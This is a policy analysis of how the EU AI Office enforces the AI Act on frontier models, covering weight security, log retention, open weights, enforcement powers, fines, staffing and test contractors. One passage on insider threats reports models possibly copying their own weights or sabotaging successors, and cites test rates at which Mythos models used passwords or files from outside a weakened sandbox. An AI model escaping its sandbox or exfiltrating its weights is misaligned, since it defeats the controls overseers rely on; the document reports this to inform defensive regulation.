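The size of the weights also helps. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in under three hours over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second. If the company limits the outgoing flow to 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes about 116 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. A limit like this doesn't stop distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

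To guard against insiders, the Code requires background checks for people who could access the weights, training in recognising and reporting threats, and a review, at least every six months, of who has access. Few people should be able to access the weights except through a restricted interface.

The Code also counts AI models as potential insiders, because a model might copy its own weights to another computer or sabotage the training of its successor. Companies must therefore run models in sandboxes, which cut them off from the rest of the network. Help Net Security reports that in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, Mythos 5.1 21% and Mythos 5.2 3.1%. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. But even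 at 3.1%, a company that runs thousands of such tasks needs a sandbox that can withstand escape attempts.

The appendix is weakest on outside reviews. The Code calls for regular independent security reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate, but a company will rarely decide that its expertise is inadequate. For dangerous capabilities, by contrast, outside testing is the norm. Outside review makes at least as much sense for security, since a company's staff may overlook the same weakness that a thief exploits. The company must give the AI Office any outside security review it has. If it replaced one protection with another, it must justify the change in its Model Report.

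These duties apply throughout the model's life, including the months before release, though a company can add protections in stages as the model becomes more capable. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay is partly to set up computing systems that better protect the weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month for this purpose.

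### Watching for misuse without reading everyone's mail

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attacker who spreads the work over many sessions and accounts. Linking those sessions and accounts requires storing conversation logs for a while. Measure 3.5 of the Code, which requires companies to monitor models after release, doesn't specify how long they should keep the logs.

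Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had promised no storage. It then deletes them unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them, according to its privacy pages. Nothing changed for ordinary subscribers, because the company already stored their conversations.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which the company correctly predicted that customers would dislike the rule. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that they considered storage incompatible with privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That reading of the GDPR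 seems too broad, because the regulation covers personal data and lets companies keep what they need for a legitimate purpose, for as long as they need it. But a law firm may owe its clients stricter secrecy, and OpenAI was offering business customers a safety system that didn't require storage.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers keep the conversation logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software searches the logs for signs of weapons work, cyberattacks or stolen passwords, and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate.

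This works well for a bank that wants to catch a thief using its account, but not if the customer is the culprit, such as a front company for a criminal group, because the warning then goes to the culprit. Anthropic might also not learn of an incident it would have to report to the AI Office. The Office should ask whether the most serious warnings also reach Anthropic, perhaps without the text of the conversation.

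In November the system was still not generally available. Until it is, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without stored logs, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends this to members of the cyber programme who already had such an arrangement. Some customers therefore temporarily have the version with fewer safeguards and no record that anyone could search across sessions. Anthropic has vetted them, but attacks have not become simpler since June, when it argued that storage was essential for catching the most sophisticated ones.

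### When anyone can download the model

Most of these safeguards depend on the company running the model on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, users can retrain the model to stop refusing, run it without the classifiers, and use it without anyone monitoring them. Withdrawal and recall, two of the remedies in Measure 4.2, then achieve almost nothing because copies stay in circulation.

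With open weights, researchers can study a model in depth, a hospital can use it without sending patient data to anyone, and no foreign government can switch it off, as happened in effect to Fable 5 in June. The Code doesn't forbid publishing weights, but safeguards must suit the way a company releases its model, so the provider of an open model can't rely on refusals that users can remove. It has to show that the risk is acceptable even after a capable attacker has retrained the model. In practice, the model must lack the dangerous ability or add little to what attackers already have.

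A company can also release a model in stages. For example, it might offer the model through its own servers for six months, monitor its use, and release the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. The Code lists withholding the weights at first as one form of staged access. This takes little effort and avoids some irreversible mistakes, but it won't reveal an attack that someone is waiting to carry out in private once the weights are released.

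### Should weaker models be exempt from theft protection?

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to" those of at least one model that anyone can download. The argument for this exemption is that a thief has no reason to spend months stealing a model when a better one is free, and that the money for guarding it would do more good elsewhere. The exemption helps small providers most and leaves the safeguards against misuse in place.

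The Code doesn't say which capabilities count. Suppose a company's model scores 40% on a general test and 45% on a virology test, while an open model scores 50% and 30%, perhaps because its developer filtered out virology papers. The company's model is inferior overall but more useful to someone making a virus. Since signatories have to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, the company shouldn't get the exemption here. The AI Office should state explicitly that a model qualifies only if a single open model is better in every area that matters for the risks the company has to assess.

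The exemption also removes protections that are unrelated to theft. Appendix 4 requires companies to check training data for signs of tampering, and customers need that check whether or not a better model is freely available. An intruder with no interest in stealing a model could still alter one that thousands of firms use.

A third objection is that one careless company can lower the standard for everyone. Once it publishes a very capable model, the Code lets every provider with a weaker model stop protecting it against theft. If ENISA is right that open models trail the frontier by 9 to 12 months, even today's strongest models could qualify for this exemption within about a year. For theft alone, the exemption is regrettable but logical, because guarding the weaker model wouldn't stop attackers from using the stronger one. The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for every systemic-risk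 model and contains no such exemption, so the AI Office has a legal basis for insisting that companies keep at least the protections against tampering.

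## What can the AI Office demand, and what can it order?

The AI Office can question a provider, test its model, order changes, take the model off the EU market and fine the provider. It can't require providers to get its approval before releasing a model, so these powers are useful only once it notices a problem.

Most cases will probably begin with a conversation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and has said these may intensify now that enforcement has begun. The Act also lets the AI Office offer a "structured dialogue" before requesting information, conducting an evaluation or issuing an order. It doesn't have to offer one, so a provider can't delay a case by insisting on talks first.

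### How a case can start

The AI Office's mildest power is monitoring. Article 89, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets it take the "necessary actions" to check whether providers follow the Act and the codes of practice. The Office doesn't need a complaint or a suspicion to do this, and can start by reading the Frameworks and Model Reports it receives.

Other people can report problems through three channels:

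| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaints | Firms that build AI systems on another company's model | Breaches of the model provider's duties | No |
| General complaints tool | Anyone | Breaches involving AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider of models or of those systems | Harmful practices and other breaches | Yes |

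A firm using the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* must explain why it qualifies and give reasons for its complaint. The Commission promises confidentiality, but PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the accused company can get access to the file when it defends itself. The Commission also keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file. A small firm whose product depends on one supplier's model may therefore decide not to complain.

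Outside researchers have no dedicated channel for reporting a model's flaws. Suppose a chemist with no ties to the provider finds a way to make a model help with nerve agents. The chemist can't complain as a downstream provider, and the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of the model provider's duties. Under *Article 85*, anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but if the complaint is about a model, the authority can only ask the Commission to act. The AI Office can act on an ordinary email, but nobody has to register it or reply, even though outsiders find many of these flaws.

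For cyber and biological risks, the whistleblower tool may be the most useful of the three. An employee may know that the company left an alarming test result out of its Model Report, an omission that is very hard to discover from outside. The AI Office can ask follow-up questions through the tool's secure inbox without learning who the person is. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's rules against retaliation to people who report breaches. Those rules work through national law and courts, so they probably offer little protection to an engineer dismissed in California.

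### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel can send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The first ground covers any general-purpose model, so the panel could warn about a small model with unusual skill in virology. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons.

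At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that is 31 votes. This rule protects providers from a few experts with a grudge, but it could delay an alert in an emergency, especially if only five or six members know enough about the risk to judge it. Those members could still warn the AI Office informally.

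After an alert, the Commission informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, whose members represent the EU countries. The Commission may then use any of its powers over models to investigate, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if the panel needs it for its own tasks.

### Requests for information

A request for information is the first step that binds the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach first. For example, it could ask for 44 transcripts from a hacking test if the Model Report contained only five.

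The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information it covers, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Act sets no minimum deadline, but before the deadline passes, a provider can ask for more time if it gives good reasons. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, though the provider remains responsible for what they write.

A provider can't ignore a "simple" request for information about a model without risking a fine. The term comes from the Omnibus's new rules for AI systems, which let the AI Office ask for information either by simple request or by formal decision. Under those rules, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct.

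Article 91 has no separate category of "simple" requests and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, and lists this separately from giving false answers. This weakens any argument that a provider can't be fined for silence because a request under Article 91 has to warn only about wrong or incomplete answers. Mondaq also distinguishes between models and systems.

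A company such as OpenAI can receive both kinds of request, one about ChatGPT as a system and one about the model inside it, so it should check the legal basis of a request before deciding whether it may decline. It may also decline to answer informal questions in a compliance dialogue, but the AI Office can then ask them in a formal request.

### Evaluating the model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can test a model to check compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. It doesn't have to request information before testing for systemic risks. It must consult the Board in both cases, but the Board has no veto.

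The Act required two implementing acts (more detailed regulations), one on how evaluations work and one on fines. The Commission adopted a single text covering both, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on 20 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

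The Commission can ask for every level of access to a model that the provider's own employees have. The Act mentions interfaces and source code, and the implementing regulation adds the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for this access, so that a provider can't offer a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

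If necessary, the Commission can have the provider switch off its logs of the evaluation, because a provider that saw the questions could train its next model on them or work out which risk the AI Office was worried about. But without logs the provider can't watch for accidents, so the evaluators need good monitoring of their own. An incident like the one that led AISI to pause its tests would be very embarrassing for a regulator.

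The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through ordinary procurement, or directly from the Scientific Panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise.

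A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because many of the best testers have worked for a large AI company. The Commission should still avoid choosing a firm that tested the same model for its provider, since the firm would be checking its own work.

### What happens to the company's secrets?

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone who works for it on these cases to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts have the same duties.

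These rules matter most for model weights. If the AI Office kept a copy, a foreign intelligence service could try to steal it from the AI Office instead of from the provider, so the AI Office would need security at least as good as the provider's. Testing the model on the provider's own computers, which the implementing regulation allows, would usually be better.

Confidentiality can also conflict with a company's right to defend itself. If the AI Office accuses a company of setting a laxer cyber tier than a competitor, and relies on the competitor's unredacted Framework, the accused company receives a version without the competitor's business secrets. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom it names can normally see the full document but may not show it to the company's staff. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these lawyers and experts.

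### Ordering a change

The Act also lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider, which is an order in practice because a provider that refuses risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure: complying with Articles 53 and 54, reducing a systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A restriction might allow only vetted customers to use a model's hacking abilities. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall aims to get back what people already have.

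The first kind of order covers Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not the safety duties in Article 55. An order to reduce a systemic risk requires a prior evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". So if a company protects its model's weights badly, the Commission can't simply order it to comply with Article 55. It can fine the company for the breach, restrict the model, or carry out an evaluation and order better protection if the evaluation raises such concern.

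The power to restrict or withdraw a model requires the measure to be "necessary and appropriate", but doesn't expressly require an evaluation first. On paper, the most drastic order is therefore easier to issue than a milder one. In practice, a court would probably ask why the Commission hadn't tried something milder, so the AI Office would be wise to evaluate first unless the danger is urgent.

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product checks. The authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. It can skip the wait in an emergency but must then hear the company as soon as possible.

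The implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

The power to order interim measures may be the AI Office's most important one against a dangerous launch, but it is open to legal challenge. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures, and the Commission's task under the Act was to write detailed procedures, not to create new powers. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that its procedural regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. The Court of Justice would have to decide any such challenge.

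A provider can also try to settle by offering, during a structured dialogue, to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the promise binding and end the case. For example, a provider might promise to offer its model's strongest cyber abilities only to vetted customers until an outside tester has tried and failed to break its filters. Settling would often be faster than a dispute over what the law requires.

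If the company breaks its promise, the safeguards prove ineffective or the risk changes significantly, the Commission can reopen the case. It is less clear whether the Commission can punish the company just for breaking the promise. The new rules for AI systems expressly allow a fine for this, whereas Article 101 mentions only measures that the Commission requested. The Commission could avoid the problem by also formally requesting the same measure.

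### How large can a fine be?

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the relevant rules of the Act, fails to answer a request for information properly, disobeys an order, or refuses access for an evaluation. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

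- For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. This is more than €15 million, so the maximum is €600 million.
- For a provider with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is €9 million. This is less than €15 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 5% of turnover.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of the company's turnover, and a start-up with almost no sales could in theory be fined €15 million. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and what the company has promised under the Code or in binding commitments.

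The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's sales. If the first provider's sales tripled to €60 billion, a €600 million fine would be only 1% of that year's sales. If a fifth of those sales came from the EU, losing access to the EU for a full year would be much worse, because the company would lose €12 billion in sales, 20 times the maximum fine.

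Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The written response can't exceed 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission generally has five years from the breach, or from the end of a continuing breach, to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for information restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent in court doesn't count. If a company hid a test result in March 2027 and the AI Office sent it a request in January 2031, the Commission would have until January 2036 to fine it.

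### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus left Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 as they were, so the AI Office's powers over models are the same as in the original Act. The large changes concern AI systems. Besides most systems from the same corporate group as the model they run on, the AI Office now supervises those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The European Union gave it much stronger tools for these systems than it has for models:

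| | Models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company decline to answer? | No | Yes, if it is a simple request |
| Can officials search offices? | The Act gives no such power | Yes, in the EU |
| Are there daily penalties? | The Act mentions them but doesn't clearly grant them | Yes, up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Must the AI Office publish its decisions? | Article 101 doesn't require it | Yes, for commitments and breaches |

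The Commission can fine a model provider for refusing access, but it has no clear power to add a penalty for each day the refusal continues. Daily penalties would be useful against such a provider. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a penalty of 5% of average daily turnover would be about €2.7 million a day, and the total would pass the €600 million maximum fine after 219 days.

A court could find that the AI Office had misused its powers over systems if it used them to get around these limits. For example, the AI Office must state the subject of each search, and it might search an AI company's Dublin office for information about the company's chatbot when it really wanted the model's biological test results. Evidence about the model that it found by chance may well be usable, because the Omnibus restricts the use of such information to the purposes of the Act, which include the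 rules for models.

The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", though this doesn't override the normal budget process. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts and that the Commission could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff. If the other posts are delayed, work on chatbots and online platforms could take staff away from checking the most dangerous models.

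The Commission can no longer use an implementing act to approve a code of practice for model providers. It assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. The Code therefore stays voluntary.

### Should a dangerous model need a licence?

The Act doesn't require providers to get a licence before releasing a model. A provider has to notify the Commission and send it documents, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Even if that is right, the provider can release the model during the evaluation unless the Commission orders it to stop.

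From December 2027, the EU will require an independent assessment of certain biometric systems before they are sold. The Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for arranging this assessment for the systems it supervises. A face-recognition tool may therefore need an independent assessment even though a model capable of taking over a company network does not need one.

There are good reasons not to license models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a three-month review of each version would have finished after the next one was ready. European defenders would get new models later than everyone else, while attackers could use stolen accounts or models released elsewhere. Approval might also give false comfort, since people often discover what a model can do only after release. And the largest companies could obtain a costly licence more easily than their smaller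 competitors.

On the other hand, a fine can't undo an epidemic or remove published weights from thousands of computers. The company also has far more information than the AI Office, which may not see the full test results before release. A licence would require the company to show that the model was safe enough before anyone could use it, instead of leaving the AI Office to find evidence of danger, possibly while attackers are already using the model.

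Licensing every model would probably be a mistake, because most new versions add little danger and the AI Office would become a bottleneck. The case for a short waiting period is much stronger when a model first reaches a company's highest cyber or biological tier, or when a company plans to publish the weights of a systemic-risk model. The company could send its complete Model Report 30 days before release, which would give the AI Office time to use the interim measures it already has.

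A month's delay would also hold back people who repair software flaws, but the company could give vetted defenders access during the delay. Signatories could accept such a delay in the next version of the Code. Making it compulsory for all companies, including those that refuse to sign, would require amending the Act.

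## Can the AI Office test models itself?

The AI Office has the legal right to test models, but only about 40 of its staff supervise the most capable ones, and it relies heavily on contractors for testing. It can probably run an existing set of questions on a new model without much help. Running a laboratory trial or building a simulated network like AISI's Zero Energy would be much harder.

### How many people work on models?

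Published staff numbers range from 35 to about 145, mostly because some cover the whole AI Office and others only its AI Safety unit. When the Commission set up the AI Office in May 2024, it planned for 140 staff, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit (Euronews, 2024). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, June 2026). An undated Commission page gives more than 125, probably an older count.

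Reports a few weeks later gave lower figures for what is almost certainly the same unit that Virkkunen described. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 people on 28 July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on reporting by Politico, gave 37 officials at about the same time. Virkkunen's higher figure may have included assistants or temporary staff, or a few people may have left. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from August, gives a total of about 145 staff and cites an estimate by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet that about 35 of them work on the most powerful models.

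AP reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Commission had estimated that the Omnibus would create work for 53 people, 15 of whom it could move from other jobs, leaving 38 posts to fill. If those are the posts AP reported, the new staff will mainly supervise chatbots and other AI systems, and the safety unit will stay about the same size rather than double.

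The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the whole AI Office. With 38 more staff, the Office would have about 183, fairly close to that total, but the safety unit would still have less than half the people the chairs wanted. Dagens PS says more than 150 people are likely to be needed.

If there are ten providers of systemic-risk models, and each has to deal with the four risks that the Code names, 40 people would be enough to assign one person to each risk at each provider. That person would have to read the provider's Framework and every Model Report, follow the research, and test models. Some of the 40 are presumably managers or lawyers, so there would be less than one person for each risk at each provider.

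### Why has hiring been slow?

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job postings with salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are decent by academic standards, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. In July, the EU AI Office (2026) advertised for contract staff, and contract work is unlikely to tempt someone with a secure job. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needs to offer competitive pay and secure contracts.

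The unit has still attracted some strong people. Its first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 but has since left.

The unit had no permanent head until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, December 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecoms policy, but none in AI safety. His lack of AI safety experience may matter less than it sounds for running a regulator's unit, as long as his staff can judge a test.

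Britain's AISI started much faster than the AI Office. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* reports that within three months AISI had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. More than 100 days after its launch, the AI Office had neither a head of safety nor a lead scientific adviser.

Even AISI has contracted for outside help with tests, according to the British procurement notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, published on Find Tender. Using contractors is therefore not a sign of failure, but AISI has enough experts to notice when a contractor's test is bad. However, AISI can't fine a company that refuses to let it test a model.

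The safety staff also do some research. They wrote a paper with the Commission's Joint Research Centre on choosing proportionate tests, and a European Commission page summarises it. Testers usually learn more from more samples or deeper access to a model, but the company then has to provide more time, data and computing power. Because the unit is so small, it also has to weigh what it could learn from a test against the staff time required.

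### The scientific adviser and the panel

The lead scientific adviser guides the AI Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, especially testing, according to the job advertisement that Euronews (2025) quoted. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty a year later. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, got the job around the time enforcement began, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

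Abate works on verification, which uses mathematics to show that a system will stay within set limits, even if its behaviour is partly random. Large language models are too complicated for most such proofs. But Abate's experience in working out exactly what a result guarantees should help in questioning companies' claims, such as a claim that a model can't do a hacking task because it failed ten times.

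The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office access to many more specialists than it could hire. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew, and no country may have more than three members. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, which includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The members' expertise includes cyber offence, misuse and how well companies protect their models. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, AI that improves itself, and whether people can still monitor what models do.

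Most members have other jobs, mainly at universities. They can tell the AI Office whether a test is sound and warn it about a model, but they can't replace staff who run tests every week.

Abate belongs to this panel too. ELLIS, a network of AI researchers, listed Abate among the newly appointed members, and the European Commission's list, last updated on 5 November, still includes Abate. If the list is current, Abate is one of the independent experts who can send the Commission a formal alert and also works for the office that would receive it. Abate should leave the panel, or at least stay out of its votes.

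### What €9.08 million buys

In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety, under the reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9.08 million, divided into six lots. The money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, and bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. A post on LessWrong, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the budgets:

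| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| CBRN | €1.8 million |
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing models as agents | €1.08 million |

The CBRN work lasts three years, so its budget is about €600,000 a year. If one specialist costs €150,000 a year, that pays for four people and leaves nothing for laboratories. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, each with up to 39 four-hour sessions, for a maximum total of almost 24,000 hours. Paying participants €15 an hour for a trial of that size could cost up to €358,000, about 60% of a year's CBRN budget, excluding equipment and supervision. The AI Office can therefore afford many computer-based tests but very few large human trials.

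According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, the contractors for the five risk lots first hold workshops with the AI Office. For biology, a workshop might start with a scenario in which someone with an undergraduate degree tries to make a known virus. Participants would divide the work into steps and estimate how much a model could help with each one. They would then agree on a threshold, such as a test score above which the AI Office should investigate further.

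These thresholds may prove the most valuable part of the contracts, because the AI Office could use well-founded thresholds of its own to explain why a company's risk tier was too high, instead of only pointing out that a competitor had set a lower one.

The contractors also fit existing public tests into the new risk models and write new tests that only the Commission can see. Private questions are unlikely to end up in a model's training data, but outside researchers can't find the mistakes in them. If the Commission uses a result to justify a fine, it will normally have to show the evidence to the company's outside lawyers and experts. The AI Office therefore needs a large stock of questions, including some that it is willing to disclose.

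Contractors must also write a reference procedure for assessing risks with these tests, and a template for reporting the results. This would make scores easier to compare, because companies allow their models different numbers of attempts. If the AI Office tests every company's models in the same way, differences between the scores will better reflect differences between the models.

The AI Office can order red-teaming or an uplift study when it needs one. It also gets regular briefings on new models, incidents, safeguards and ways of drawing out a model's abilities, so it should hear about any new technique that shows earlier tests underestimated a model.

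The lot for testing AI agents provides software, cloud support and methods for tests in which the model acts on its own. Cyber tests depend on this support because the model has to run programs, process the output and try other approaches.

### Who won, and what have they delivered?

As of early December 2026, the winner of the CBRN lot is public, but the winners of the cyber offence and agent-testing lots do not appear to be. This is unfortunate, because cyber offence is the largest lot and the area where models have improved most visibly. There may be a security reason for not naming the people who write secret hacking tests, but without their names the public can't check whether they work for the companies whose models they will test.

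Little is public about what the contractors have delivered. Technopolis Group, the consultancy leading the sociotechnical work, held its first project meeting in January 2026, and its work will run until the end of 2028. If the other contracts have a similar schedule, they are about a third of the way through. No risk models or thresholds seem to have been published. The AI Office has to keep the tests secret, but it could publish its thresholds and reference procedure without revealing any questions. Companies would then know what standard to expect, and outsiders could judge whether it was strict enough.

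### Who works on CBRN risks?

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety and tries to break models' safeguards, leads the CBRN consortium. It promises threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models in its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI works on risk modelling, as it has done for cyberattacks. The three subcontractors are GovAI, which helps with threat modelling, Nemesys Insights, which contributes knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Equistamp, which does the engineering for the tests. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

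SecureBio (2026) describes its own part in more detail. It will:

- supply existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test;
- write new ones for threats that those tests don't cover;
- check the quality of the tests and compare models' scores with those of human experts;
- build the software that runs the tests.

The new tests matter much more than the existing ones, because the AI Office would learn almost nothing from another high score on the virology test. Comparing models with human experts is also worth the money, since a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how a trained biologist would do.

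Biology seems to be the consortium's strongest area. Nemesys Insights is the only member whose announced role specifically includes chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Nothing public suggests that any of the six members can use classified nuclear information on the AI Office's behalf, so the Office will probably still need a government's help to test models for nuclear weapons risks.

### Can contractors be independent of AI companies?

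Few people can write a good virology test, and AI companies want their help too. The industry's Frontier Model Forum supported SecureBio's test, and Anthropic uses it. SecureBio therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with companies that the AI Office may have to fine, although this doesn't make its test any worse.

A contractor that earns a lot from an AI company might hesitate to design a test that the company's next model would fail. Its staff could also compromise the secrecy of the private tests without meaning to, because someone who writes questions for the Commission and later helps a company prepare its biology tests will still remember those questions.

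Contracts with other governments are less worrying, because those governments don't sell models and the experience should make the tests better. SecureBio also works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and, according to Find a Tender, SaferAI won a British public contract in October 2025.

Two members of the Scientific Panel also come from organisations in the consortium: Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. The AI Office pays for these organisations' work, while the panel is supposed to advise the Office independently and warn it about dangers it has missed. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, and two people out of 60 can't decide a vote that needs 31. But they shouldn't advise the panel on tests that their organisations helped to write.

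The AI Office could refuse to hire anyone who works for an AI company, but this would exclude many of the people who know how to test models. The LessWrong post complained that EU contracts for AI work usually go to standard consultants who are good at paperwork but know little about the subject. Its author has a commercial interest in this complaint, because they work for a firm that helps organisations bid for such contracts. Even so, independent contractors need to know the subject well enough to tell a hard virology question from an easy one.

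A better rule would make contractors disclose how much they earn from each AI company, and bar the people who write private tests from working for AI companies until the contract ends. AI Office staff should also write some of the questions, so that no contractor has seen the whole test. The Commission must already consider recent contracts with AI providers when it appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, and it should hold the people who write the tests to the same standard.

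Similar rules are planned for evaluators whom the companies hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, scheduled for 15 July, on how independent and well qualified those evaluators should be. In its Action Plan, the Commission promised to propose criteria and noted that most of the leading external evaluators are based outside the EU.

The Action Plan also promises support for an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. It would help the AI Office regulate, but would also test models for the companies to help them comply with the Code. This could be the worst conflict of interest, because the same organisation might first help a company justify releasing a model and later help the AI Office decide whether the release was legal. The Commission should at least require a different team for each job, and preferably a different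 organisation whenever it suspects a breach.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

The AI Office needs access to a model to test it. Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026 and gave about 40 partner organisations access through Project Glasswing. Outside the United States, AISI also got access, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*, but the EU's institutions had to ask for it. The Commission couldn't force Anthropic to grant access because its enforcement powers didn't start until August. OpenAI was more forthcoming and gave the Commission access to a new model in May, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

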